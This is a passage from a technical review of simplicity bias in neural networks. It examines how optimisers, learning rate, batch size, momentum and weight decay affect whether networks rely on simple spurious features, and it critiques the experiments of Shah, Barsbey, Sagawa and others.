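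This failure is more telling because Shah and colleagues chose the settings by validation accuracy, and their validation data favoured the complex features. When a spurious feature works as well in the validation data as in the training data, this kind of selection does little to favour a network that avoids it. Here, a network that used even one slab correctly could have scored 100%, and the search would have selected it over every network at 95%. The best of the 180 combinations scored about 95%, so none of the others can have scored much higher. The search could still have missed a network that relied on the slabs but had learned them badly, since a validation score of 80%, for example, would have ruled it out.

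The control also doesn't explain why the networks ignored the slabs. It shows that 40,000 examples are enough to learn them, but once a network has learned the linear coordinate, most of the remaining gradient comes from the roughly 4,000 examples in the ambiguous strip, which may be too few to learn a seven-slab in 50 dimensions. If so, the networks memorised those examples for lack of data, and the same optimiser might have given a different result with a larger dataset. Training on 4,000 examples of the slabs alone would have tested this.

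The search covered only small, fully connected networks trained at a constant learning rate, whereas image networks usually train with a rate that falls over time. Runs stopped once the network had fitted the training data, so the search couldn't detect features that a network learns only afterwards. Such learning would have been slow anyway, because with cross-entropy an average loss of 0.01 leaves an average gradient weight of about 0.01, a fiftieth of its value at the start.

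Shah and colleagues capped weight decay at 0.0005 because higher values gave 95% accuracy on both training and test data, even after 10 million updates. Stronger decay stopped the networks from memorising the noise but did not make them use the slabs instead, so the cap matters less than it might seem. However, the paper does not give randomised accuracies for these runs.

The selected learning rate for the largest network is 1.0, which is not among the five values listed for the grid, so either the list is incomplete or the entry is a misprint. This has little effect on the conclusion, because the other five networks reached nearly the same accuracies with listed settings. The selected learning rates range from 0.01 to 1.0 and the batch sizes from 16 to 256, as one would expect if many settings performed about equally well and small random differences determined which was selected.

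Shah and colleagues state that the result does not necessarily mean that SGD and its variants cannot reduce simplicity bias. A grid search that finds no working setting rules out only the settings it tried, on the data it used.

### Other optimisers and other starting points

Shah and colleagues also replaced SGD with RMSProp and Adam, which divide each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. They tested each optimiser with four nonlinear functions (ReLU, leaky ReLU, PReLU and tanh) in a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, on two datasets. In all 24 combinations, the AUC with the simplest feature shuffled was between 0.495 and 0.502.

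This is weaker evidence about Adam than the grid search is about SGD. In both datasets the simplest feature alone predicted the labels perfectly, so the networks could not improve their accuracy by using the slabs. Shah and colleagues ran the grid search on the noisy dataset, but only with SGD. The random rotation may also have put Adam at a disadvantage. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, but after the rotation no first-layer weight corresponds to a single feature, so Adam cannot give a slab a larger step than the linear coordinate.

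Several other changes to SGD training had no effect on the bias on the noiseless data with one linear coordinate and seven-slabs. Shah and colleagues tried dropout rates of up to 10% together with two strengths of weight decay (0.01 and 0.001 according to the text, 0.01 and 0.0001 according to the table). They also multiplied the initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 10. The AUC with the linear coordinate shuffled stayed between 0.49 and 0.51. Larger initial weights made no difference here, although they brought the learning times of the two features closer together in the linear network of the previous section. That calculation doesn't apply to a slab, because a slab has no linear correlation with the label.

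The effect does not depend on having many complex features and only one simple one, a possibility raised in the meta-review. With one linear coordinate and one seven-slab coordinate, the AUC was 0.51 when the linear coordinate was shuffled and 1.00 when the slab coordinate was shuffled.

Only a change of starting point made a difference. One of the reviewers of Shah and colleagues' paper had suggested starting from a network that already used a complex feature, and mixing its weights with random ones to see when training would switch to the simple one. Shah and colleagues trained a network on seven-slabs until it reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced a slab that it did not use with a linear coordinate and continued training from

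$$w = \alpha\, w_{\text{slab}} + (1-\alpha)\, w_{\text{random}}.$$

With $\alpha$ below one half, the network ended up using only the linear coordinate. With larger values it still relied on the slabs, but much less than at the start of training. Even at $\alpha = 1$, where training began from the slab network itself, it also learned to use the linear coordinate. Shah and colleagues suggest this happened because the slab network's training loss was not yet zero, so gradient descent could still lower it by using the linear coordinate.

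This experiment shows that the objective has more than one good solution on these data and that SGD can end at different ones. The relative speed of learning can therefore affect the final network, so the choice of optimiser could matter. But the solutions that use the slabs are hard to reach from random weights, and SGD partly moves away from them even when it starts there.

### Ensembles and adversarial training

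An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, could reduce simplicity bias if different random starts led the networks to use different features. This happened on data with only five-slabs, because no feature was simpler than the rest. Single networks trained on too little data reached about 75% test accuracy, and ensembles of five and ten improved on this by about 15% and 20%. Shah and colleagues then used seven-slabs and a linear coordinate with enough noise to limit its accuracy to 75%. Every network relied on the linear coordinate and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten stayed at 75%.

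Morwani and colleagues obtained more varied ensembles by changing the input. They trained one network, removed the input directions it depended on, and trained the next network on what was left. Like Shah and colleagues' control, this relies on networks readily learning complex features once the simple one is gone. On real image data, these ensembles were more robust to random noise.

Adversarial training changes the objective by altering each input, within a fixed distance, in the way that raises the loss most. If the distance is large enough, only a classifier with a large margin can have a low loss, and it has to use the complex features. Shah and colleagues tested this on ten five-slabs with a small margin and ten seven-slabs with a margin three times as large. By their calculation, the five-slabs alone can protect against changes of up to 0.30, and all the features together can protect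 against changes of up to 0.62.

Networks with two layers of 1,000 units stayed perfectly accurate under changes of up to 0.25 using only the five-slabs. From 0.30, where the seven-slabs became necessary, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%. The networks were large enough to represent the robust classifier, and ordinary SGD could learn the seven-slabs from the same amount of data. Adversarial training made the complex features necessary, but gradient-based training still didn't find a solution that used them, so simplicity bias here isn't only due to the objective failing to favour one feature over another.

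On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to at least 98%, but Shah and colleagues conclude that the networks still ignored the photographs. Their supporting table lists accuracies of about 50% with the photographs shuffled, which would mean the networks relied on them. But the table gives the same figure for ordinary SGD networks, and elsewhere in the paper those networks kept an AUC of 1.00 with shuffled photographs. The table's heading is therefore probably wrong, and the figures are probably for shuffled digits.

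### Constructed data and later work

The reviewers' main objection was that the datasets were built to produce the result. One can construct a problem on which any given bias does harm, and according to the meta-review, such problems should not be taken as evidence that simplicity bias harms networks trained on natural images. This limits what we can conclude from the search about practice, but it is a weaker objection to using the datasets to compare optimisers, because an optimiser that removed simplicity bias in general should also remove it on these datasets.

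Morwani and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two sets of real photographs, Waterbirds and Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet). They tested whether a network's output depends on only a few directions in its input while the remaining directions still contain enough information for a second network to classify accurately. They found this on both datasets, though their theory and definition are for networks with one hidden layer.

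Other researchers have reduced the bias on related data by changing something other than the optimiser. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) describe their method as the first to evade it. They train a set of models with a penalty that pushes them towards different features. They also argue that good performance on a different kind of data requires information beyond the usual training examples, such as several training environments. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) supplies such information for the slab data by dividing the training examples into domains. The noise in the linear feature varies between domains while the slab stays reliable in all of them, so a training method can use the differences between domains to favour the slab.

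Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, explain how a network can learn a complex feature and still barely use it. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish the digits 1 and 5 on coloured backgrounds. Of the 32 units in its last hidden layer, 26 closely followed the colour and only 4 the shape. A maximum-margin classifier on top of such units gives equal weight to equally informative copies, so a feature that appears $n$ times receives $n$ times the total weight of an equally good feature that appears once. Adding a penalty and retraining the last layer raised accuracy on randomly coloured digits from 59.1% to 64.9%. The hidden units stayed the same, so the gain came from the changed objective for the last layer.

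Adam has done better on other data than it did on the slabs. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits with a coloured patch in the corner reached 86% test accuracy with Adam and 66.6% with SGD. However, Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam can also do worse than SGD when the data contain a spurious feature.

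## Learning rate, batch size and momentum

Learning rate, batch size and momentum can only affect which features a network learns by changing the path of training. They do this mostly through two quantities, the effective length of a step and the amount of random noise in it. Shah and colleagues searched 180 settings, across which the noise varied by a factor of almost 400,000, and the networks still used only the simple feature. On other data, both quantities matter, but they can have opposite effects.

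### How the settings combine

Under SGD with momentum $\mu$, a gradient enters the current step with weight $\eta$, the next step with weight $\eta\mu$, the one after with $\eta\mu^2$, and so on. Its total contribution is

$$\eta(1+\mu+\mu^2+\dots) = \frac{\eta}{1-\mu},$$

which is the effective step.

The gradient from a batch of $B$ random examples equals the full gradient plus an error of variance $\Sigma/B$, where $\Sigma$ is the variance of a single example's gradient. Over a training time $t$, SGD without momentum takes $t/\eta$ steps, and each adds an error of variance $\eta^2\Sigma/B$. The accumulated variance is therefore $t\,\eta\,\Sigma/B$. Putting the effective step in place of $\eta$ gives a noise scale of

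$$\frac{\eta}{B(1-\mu)}.$$

Without momentum, this is $\eta/B$, the ratio that sets the noise in the SGD models in *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) and *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022).

With $\eta = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.9$ and $B = 100$, the effective step is 1 and the noise scale is 0.01. Turning momentum off and raising $\eta$ to 1 leaves both unchanged. Turning momentum off and cutting the batch to 10, with $\eta$ still at 0.1, also keeps the noise scale at 0.01 but reduces the effective step to 0.1, so two runs can have the same noise scale and different effective steps.

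The approximation holds only if the gradient stays nearly constant over about $1/(1-\mu)$ steps (ten in this example) and the effective step is well below the size at which training becomes unstable. The batch must also be a small fraction of the dataset, because the noise disappears when every step uses all the examples.

### The penalty in a finite step

The equations for the two-feature linear network assumed vanishingly small steps. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated the leading correction for steps of finite length. Suppose that the weights follow the smooth path $dw/dt = -\nabla L$ for a time $\eta$, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A Taylor expansion gives

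$$w(\eta) = w - \eta\nabla L + \frac{\eta^2}{2}H\nabla L + \dots$$

A gradient descent step contains only the first two terms. A smooth path that ends where the step ends must cancel the third, so it needs an extra velocity of $-\tfrac{\eta}{2}H\nabla L$. Since the gradient of $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ is $2H\nabla L$, this is the smooth path for the modified loss

$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2.$$

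The remaining error is of order $\eta^3$ per step. As *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) points out, the method assumes a very smooth loss, but the loss of a ReLU network has kinks wherever a unit switches on or off. The correction is well enough established that *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses its known coefficient to test a method of estimating such penalties.

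*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) gives the same formula for a step on a random batch, using that batch's loss and gradient. Averaged over batches, the squared norm of the batch gradient is $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ plus the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the batch size $B$. SGD therefore also mildly penalises differences between the examples' gradients, in proportion to $\eta/B$.

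The penalty $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ is zero at every minimum of the loss, so it does not favour one exact minimum over another. It can only change the route, and the linear network shows by how much. While a feature of strength $s$ is still tiny, each step multiplies its weights by $1+\eta s$. For features of strength 4 and 1, the ratio of the two growth rates is

$$\frac{\ln(1+4\eta)}{\ln(1+\eta)}.$$

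The ratio is 4 for tiny steps, 3.5 at $\eta = 0.1$ and 3.1 at $\eta = 0.25$, where the strong feature becomes unstable. Within the stable range, larger steps help the weak feature catch up only slightly.

### Noise that suppresses weak features

Noise has the opposite effect in the same kind of network. As at the saddle points described earlier, a hidden unit whose weights are all zero receives no gradient, whichever batch is drawn. Close to zero, the noise in its weights is proportional to the weights themselves. For example, if each step multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the weight's average does not change. But one step of each kind leaves it at 0.75 of its earlier value, so in a typical run it shrinks. Chen and colleagues call this stochastic collapse. Enough noise can keep a unit at zero even if increasing its weights would lower the loss.

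Chen and colleagues worked this out for a two-layer linear network with noise of amplitude $\zeta$. From a small start, a feature of strength $s$ typically grows at the rate $2s - \eta\zeta^2$. With $\eta\zeta^2 = 1$, features of strength 4 and 1 grow at rates 7 and 1 instead of 8 and 2, so the ratio rises from 4 to 7. Without noise, the network learns the weak feature later than the strong one, but once $\eta\zeta^2$ exceeds 2 it never learns the weak feature. Chen and colleagues regard this as useful because weak features in their model are mostly noise in the training data, but a weak core feature would be lost in the same way.

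They also looked for collapse in two image networks, a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). They discarded neurons with very small weights, counted near-identical ones once, and found that higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons. Keeping the learning rate at 0.1 long after the accuracy had levelled off, then lowering it to 0.01, reduced the count further and raised the final test accuracy. But changing the batch size changed the count irregularly, which a simple dependence on $\eta/B$ does not explain.

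Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute a similar effect to the stage of training when the steps are too long for the loss to fall. The weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss surface, and the loss stays roughly constant. SGD's noise grows with the loss, so the noise persists too. They measured the average share of a layer's units that are active and distinct, counting units with a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. Near the output of a 100-layer DenseNet, this share was typically 50% to 60% after training with small steps and 10% to 20% with larger ones. On CIFAR-100, without momentum or data augmentation, test error was 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. They leave open whether the sparser features caused the lower error.

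The most complete proof concerns label-noise SGD, which adds fresh random noise to the labels at every step. Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, studied a two-layer network whose output is the sum of its hidden units. Once the network fits the data, ordinary batch noise vanishes, but label noise keeps the weights moving among the solutions that fit. They drift towards the flattest one, as measured by the sum of the loss's second derivatives. There, every hidden unit computes the same linear function on the training examples. With $m$ units and nonlinear function $\phi$, unit $j$ satisfies

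$$\theta_j^\top x_i = \phi^{-1}(y_i/m)$$

for every example $i$.

The proof requires a small learning rate and a smooth $\phi$, such as $x^3 + \nu x$ with $\nu > 0$, which rules out ReLU. It also requires the training examples to be linearly independent, so there must be at least as many input dimensions as examples. A single linear feature can then fit any labels. With more examples than dimensions, Gatmiry and colleagues observed several clusters of units instead of one. The theorem shows that noise makes the units alike, but it doesn't compare a simple feature with a complex one when both predict the label.

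### Oscillation that teaches a weak feature

Learning rates above the stable range can do much more to help a network learn a weak feature. *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu et al., 2023) studies images that all contain a weak signal, and most of which also contain a strong one, meaning a longer vector. It uses a two-layer convolutional network with squared ReLU activations, trained with squared-error loss. With a small learning rate, the weights for the weak signal stay near their initial size, so the network can only guess on images without the strong signal. With a large rate, the network also learns the weak signal, provided its outputs keep oscillating around their targets.

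A calculation with one example and the signal sizes from their simulation shows why. Let $f$ be the output multiplied by the label, so that the target is 1, and suppose the strong signal supplies almost all of it. At a learning rate of 1.2, each step multiplies the strong signal's weights by $1 + 1.2(1-f)$ and the weak signal's weights by $1 + 0.048(1-f)$. The output settles into alternating between 1.30 and 0.53. The strong weights shrink to 0.64 of their size and then grow by a factor of 1.56, returning to where they started. The errors $1-f$ alternate between $-0.30$ and $+0.47$. Their average is positive, so the weak weights grow by about 0.8% every two steps, or tenfold in about 600 steps.

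At a learning rate of 0.1, the output approaches 1 smoothly, and the weights stop growing when it gets there. If the strong weights have grown a hundredfold by then, the weak ones have grown by only 20%. Oscillation prevents this starvation by keeping the error from vanishing. The effect also requires more than a single layer of linear weights. In a linear model, each step adds to a weight instead of multiplying it. The strong weight would stay bounded only if the errors cancelled, and the weak signal would then gain nothing.

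The theorem is narrower than this mechanism, because Lu and colleagues assume the oscillation instead of deriving it and require a strong signal at least 100 times as long as the weak one. For the network in their simulation, the theorem permits learning rates from 0.5 to 0.8. The simulation used a rate of 1.2 and a strong signal five times as long as the weak one, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test the theorem. In the one-example calculation, oscillation dies out at any rate below 1.0, which includes the whole permitted range, so the theorem's conditions may be hard to satisfy together.

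### Large learning rates and the order of learning

A widely used schedule starts with a large learning rate and lowers it later. *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate in Training* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) attributes its success to the order in which the network learns. The paper's data contain two patterns. One is linearly separable but so noisy that learning it takes many examples. The other has three nearby directions, the middle one labelled positive and the outer two negative. It needs a nonlinear boundary but takes few examples to memorise. Some examples contain only one pattern, but most contain both.

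They prove that with a small learning rate, the network memorises the nonlinear pattern first. Examples with both patterns then provide little further gradient, so the network has to learn the linear pattern from the few examples that contain only that pattern. This is gradient starvation with the roles reversed, since learning the feature that needs more linear pieces leaves little gradient for learning the linear one. A large initial rate adds too much noise for the hidden units to keep the precise arrangement that the nonlinear pattern requires. The network therefore learns the linear pattern from all the examples that contain it, and learns the nonlinear one only after the rate drops.

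To test this on photographs, Li and colleagues added a 7-by-7-pixel patch to CIFAR-10. About 20% of the images had no patch, 16% showed only a patch, and 64% had both. A network trained at a small learning rate picked up the patch very quickly and scored 70% on clean images, compared with about 83% when trained on the full dataset without patches. With a large initial rate, the network memorised the patch only after the rate dropped. They got the same delay at a small rate by adding random noise to the inputs of the hidden units and reducing it later, so noise was enough to delay memorisation without larger steps.

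The large learning rate made networks rely less on an artificial shortcut, but it did not weaken simplicity bias as measured by the number of linear pieces. In the theorem it strengthened that bias, because the network learned the linear pattern first. If a simple feature is one that can be learned from few examples, the patch was the simple feature, and the large rate reduced networks' reliance on it. The experiment matches the theorem only loosely, because the photographs are not linearly separable.

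### Large learning rates and spurious features

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct recent test in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They trained networks at many constant learning rates, up to the point where training diverged or accuracy dropped sharply. Most runs used plain SGD without weight decay and continued until the network fitted every training example. In the test images, the spurious feature carried no information about the label.

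In the coloured digits, the colour matches the label in 97.5% of training images. The two-digit images show a dim core digit beside a brighter spurious one, which also matches the label 97.5% of the time. In the ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, the photograph is the core feature and the digit is the spurious one, matching the label 90% of the time. In the parity task, both features are strings of bits, and the label depends on whether the longer string has an odd number of ones.

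| Data | Network | Learning rates | Lowest test accuracy | Highest test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Coloured digits | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Two digits | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.01 | 35.2% | 35.4% |
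| Parity | Fully connected | 0.01 to 0.75 | 55.3% | 85.7% |

The accuracies are the lowest and highest in each sweep, rather than those at the smallest and largest learning rates, but the plots by Barsbey and colleagues show accuracy rising with the learning rate. The gains vary widely between networks. On MNIST-CIFAR, the fully connected network gained almost nothing, even though Barsbey and colleagues had made its task easier by giving 25% of the training images the wrong digit. On CelebA, where they fine-tuned a pretrained transformer with AdamW, a variant of Adam, worst-group accuracy ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2%.

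Their explanation starts when the network is predicting from the spurious feature. Large steps make the logits grow quickly, so the network becomes confidently wrong on the examples where that feature misleads. In the earlier example of a simple feature that is right 95% of the time, small steps lead to logit margins of 2.94 where the feature is right and $-2.94$ where it misleads. At those margins, the misleading examples supply half the gradient. If a large step overshoots to 6 and $-6$, they supply about 96% of it.

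In the same example, this overshoot weakens the signal for a complex feature that is always right, reducing its average gradient weight from 0.095 to 0.052. It mainly pushes the simple feature's weights back down, which agrees with the "resets" of spurious neurons that Barsbey and colleagues observed in one of their networks. The complex feature gains when the simple one contributes less and the loss is high again, much as in the oscillation that Lu and colleagues analysed.

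As evidence for the mechanism, Barsbey and colleagues report that, across runs, test accuracy correlates very strongly with the largest share of a batch's loss that misleading examples reached during training. However, the learning rate could raise both quantities independently. The mechanism also needs examples that the simple feature misclassifies with high confidence. In the noisy data of Shah and colleagues' grid search, the misclassified examples all lay close to the threshold, so large learning rates had few such examples to act on.

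### Sparse networks and simple features

These studies seem to show that large learning rates both strengthen and weaken simplicity bias. The conflict arises partly because the studies measure simplicity differently. Andriushchenko et al. and Gatmiry et al. measure how many different things the hidden units compute. By that measure, a network whose only distinct unit detects the complex feature would be extremely simple. In their learning-rate sweeps, Barsbey et al. measure which input feature the predictions depend on.

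Barsbey and colleagues found that large learning rates made activations sparser and increased the use of core features. They conclude that sparsity is a by-product of large learning rates and not the reason for the better test accuracy, because some rates were high enough to raise accuracy but too low to make activations sparser.

A higher learning rate eliminates the weak feature in Chen and colleagues' model but allows the network to learn it in Lu and colleagues' model, even though both define simplicity by strength. The models differ in the source of the fluctuations. Chen and colleagues assume small steps with random noise, which shrinks weak weights. In Lu and colleagues' model, the strong signal overshoots and leaves an error that weak weights can use. Raising the learning rate alone increases both the noise and the overshoot. Raising the batch size in proportion would keep the noise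 constant while the steps became longer, which would show whether the noise or the overshoot matters on a given dataset.

### Momentum and batch size on their own

Barsbey and colleagues also varied, one at a time, the momentum and batch size in a ResNet-18. They list batch-size values from 0.01 to 0.33, presumably reciprocals, which would mean batches of 100 down to 3. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy in each sweep.

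| Setting varied | Coloured digits | MNIST-CIFAR | Two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, from 0.001 to between 0.1 and 0.25 | 72.3% to 92.2% | 24.3% to 47.5% | 88.1% to 96.4% |
| Momentum, from 0.1 to 0.99 | 68.4% to 91.2% | 25.9% to 46.4% | 85.6% to 95.7% |
| Batch size, from 100 to 3 | 68.4% to 90.3% | 26.0% to 46.2% | 85.4% to 96.6% |

Raising momentum from 0.1 to 0.99 makes the effective step 90 times longer, about the same change as in the learning-rate sweeps. The accuracies are similar, as one would expect if momentum mainly lengthens the step. Batch size changes the noise but not the effective step. The noise scale would suggest that the smallest batches gave the best results. If they did, noise helped the network learn the core feature on these data, unlike in Chen and colleagues' linear network.

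The best accuracies for the three settings differ by at most two points on each dataset. On MNIST-CIFAR, all three are below 48%, whereas Li and colleagues' network reached about 83% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, though with a different architecture. Tuning any one of these settings made the network rely less on the digit, but its accuracy stayed well below what a network can achieve from the photographs.

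Learning rate, batch size and momentum do not affect the final solution of a linear model that starts from zero weights, trains on squared error and converges to an exact fit. Each gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. Momentum only adds up earlier gradients, and a smaller batch only leaves some inputs out of the sum, so the weights are always a weighted sum of training inputs. Only one such set of weights fits all the labels, so every run that fits them exactly reaches the same solution. Momentum can therefore change which features the final model uses only when the model is nonlinear in its weights or when training stops early.

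Random batches are not essential for good test accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, by Geiping and colleagues, in which full-batch gradient descent matched SGD once the loss included an explicit penalty on the gradient's size. The penalty has the same form as Barrett and Dherin's correction, but adding it explicitly changes the objective. In experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues on a simple linear network, full-batch gradient descent generally missed the sparsest solution that SGD found, even with long steps. Neither comparison included a simple and a complex feature that both predicted the label, so neither shows how removing noise would affect simplicity bias.

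## Weight decay and what a hyperparameter search selects

Weight decay changes the objective, so it can change which solution is best as well as how training reaches it. It could strengthen or weaken simplicity bias. A penalty on large weights favours networks that use a few strong features, which should strengthen the bias. But the penalty also discourages memorising the exceptions to a spurious feature, which might lead a network to rely more on the core feature. Which effect is larger depends on the rest of the objective, and the benefit researchers report depends on how they choose among their trained networks.

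### Penalty and shrinkage

With the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ added to the loss $L$, a plain SGD step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta(\nabla L + \lambda w_t) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\nabla L.$$

Penalising the weights is therefore the same as shrinking each one by the fraction $\eta\lambda$ at every step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) point out in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that this makes the best learning rate and the best penalty depend on each other. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with SGD, the best combinations of the two lay along a diagonal, so changing only one could make a good setting worse.

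Adam breaks the equivalence because it divides each weight's step by $s_i$, the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the shrinkage by $s_i$ too. Take two weights of equal size, one with typical gradients of 1 and the other of 0.01. The penalty shrinks the second about a hundred times faster. AdamW, the variant that Loshchilov and Hutter proposed, leaves the shrinkage out of the division, so both weights lose the same fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step. If the $s_i$ stayed fixed, AdamW's step would be

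$$w_i - \frac{\eta}{s_i}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} + \lambda s_i w_i\right),$$

which is Adam's step on the loss plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i w_i^2$, a penalty that is heaviest on the weights with the largest gradients. In practice the $s_i$ change at every step, and *Adam-family Methods with Decoupled Weight Decay in Deep Learning* (2023) concludes that AdamW has no clear objective function.

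Replacing SGD with AdamW at the same $\lambda$ thus changes both what training minimises and how it does so. Loshchilov and Hutter found that AdamW had about 15% lower test error on images, in relative terms, than Adam with the penalty, but overall test error doesn't show which features a network uses.

### Why the penalty favours strong features

The two-layer linear network from earlier shows the first effect exactly. A feature of target strength $s$ has learned strength $a = uv$, and for a given $a$ the penalty is smallest when $u = v$, where it equals $\lambda a$. The objective for that feature is then

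$$\tfrac12(s-a)^2 + \lambda a,$$

and its minimum is at $a = s-\lambda$, or at zero if $s$ is below $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, features of strength 4 and 1 end at 3 and 0, so the network loses a quarter of the strong feature and all of the weak one. In a network with a single layer, the penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}a^2$ and the minimum is at $s/(1+\lambda)$, which gives 2 and 0.5 and keeps the ratio at four to one. Every optimiser that reaches the minimum drops the weak feature in the two-layer network. At the common default of 0.0001, however, the penalty removes only features that are extremely weak to begin with.

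Deeper networks behave similarly. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that moderate weight decay produces low-rank weight matrices, while too much shrinks them to zero.

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, derive low rank from the SGD updates alone, without any assumption about the data. In a fully connected layer, one example's gradient is a matrix of rank one. Each step shrinks the existing weights and adds the gradients of $B$ examples, so after $n$ steps the layer consists of $nB$ recent rank-one matrices plus an old part that has shrunk by a factor of $(1-\eta\lambda)^n$. Once the size of the weights has settled, the layer is within a relative error $\varepsilon$ of a matrix whose rank is at most

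$$\frac{B\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{\eta\lambda}.$$

This bound is far too loose to be useful at ordinary settings. With $B = 128$, $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.0005$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 7.7 million, many times the width of any usual layer. To get a bound below the width, Galanti and colleagues used batches of six, strong weight decay, a layer of 10,000 units and a relative error of 0.3.

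Their measurements are more informative. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average rank fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and more weight decay, and without weight decay the batch size hardly affected it. The effect on test accuracy was marginal. Because the argument doesn't use the data, it can't show which features survive. A matrix of rank one can also still carry a complex feature that earlier layers have computed.

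### The exceptions to a spurious feature

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates memorisation with a linear classifier. Its inputs contain a core feature that always matches the label, a spurious feature that matches it in 90% of examples but has four times the scale, and 1,200 coordinates of random noise. With ordinary training, the classifier used the spurious feature for the majority and memorised each exception by its unique noise pattern.

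Each memorised pattern needs its own weight, whereas the core feature would correct all the exceptions at once. A penalty on the weights might therefore favour the core feature over memorisation. But training could also leave the exceptions misclassified, because they are few and add little to the average loss.

Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with weak and strong penalties under two objectives. One was the ordinary average loss. The other, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the average loss of the group where that loss is highest, so every training example needs a group label. The strong penalty had a coefficient of 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, compared with a default of 0.0001. They also tried stopping after one pass through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

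| Objective | Regularisation | Waterbirds, training | Waterbirds, test | CelebA, training | CelebA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | default | 100.0% | 60.0% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Average loss | strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Average loss | one pass | 7.1% | 6.7% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
| Group DRO | default | 100.0% | 76.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | strong penalty | 97.5% | 84.6% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
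| Group DRO | one pass | 74.2% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

Under the average loss, the strong penalty stopped memorisation, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments, but the networks then got the exceptions wrong. On Waterbirds, worst-group test accuracy fell by almost 39 points. Early stopping did even worse, as one would expect if a network learns the background before the bird.

Group DRO alone did little on CelebA, and strong weight decay alone was not enough either. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it minimises both the average loss and the worst-group loss. Strong weight decay prevented the network from fitting every example, and group DRO then prevented it from fitting the other groups at the smallest group's expense.

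The strong-penalty runs also used a learning rate 100 times lower on Waterbirds and 10 times lower on CelebA, because Sagawa and colleagues chose the highest rate at which training was stable for each penalty. Comparing default and strong penalties therefore changes both the penalty and the learning rate. The comparison between objectives avoids this problem because both used the same settings, and the gap between them is 63 points on Waterbirds and 49 on CelebA.

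The models still generalised worse on small groups than on large ones. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. This raised the strong-penalty results to 90.5% and 87.8%. On MultiNLI, a language task in which negation words are the spurious feature, stronger penalties did not help, but early stopping with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

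The effect of giving rare groups more weight in the average loss likewise depends on regularisation. Idrissi and colleagues explain that unpenalised logistic regression on separable data converges to the same maximum-margin classifier whatever positive weights the examples are given. Discarding examples from the large groups can change that classifier, because it may remove the examples that determine the margin.

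Weight decay also matters in some methods that use masks to guide which parts of an input a network relies on. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) ranks it among the most important hyperparameters for avoiding spurious features on complex data, though one tested method was insensitive to it.

### Choosing between two trained networks

A hyperparameter search trains many networks and keeps one, usually the one with the highest validation accuracy. This choice can favour a network that uses the simple feature, even if some settings produced a network that uses the complex feature.

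Suppose the label always equals a complex feature $c$, and a simple feature $s$ agrees with $c$ in every validation example. Model S predicts from $s$, which it identifies correctly 99% of the time. Model C predicts from $c$, which is harder to identify, and is correct 97% of the time, so the search keeps model S. On examples where $s$ and $c$ conflict, model S is right only when it misidentifies $s$, which is 1% of the time, while model C is still right 97% of the time.

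| Validation examples | Selection rule | Model S | Model C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agreeing | average accuracy | 99.0% | 97.0% | S |
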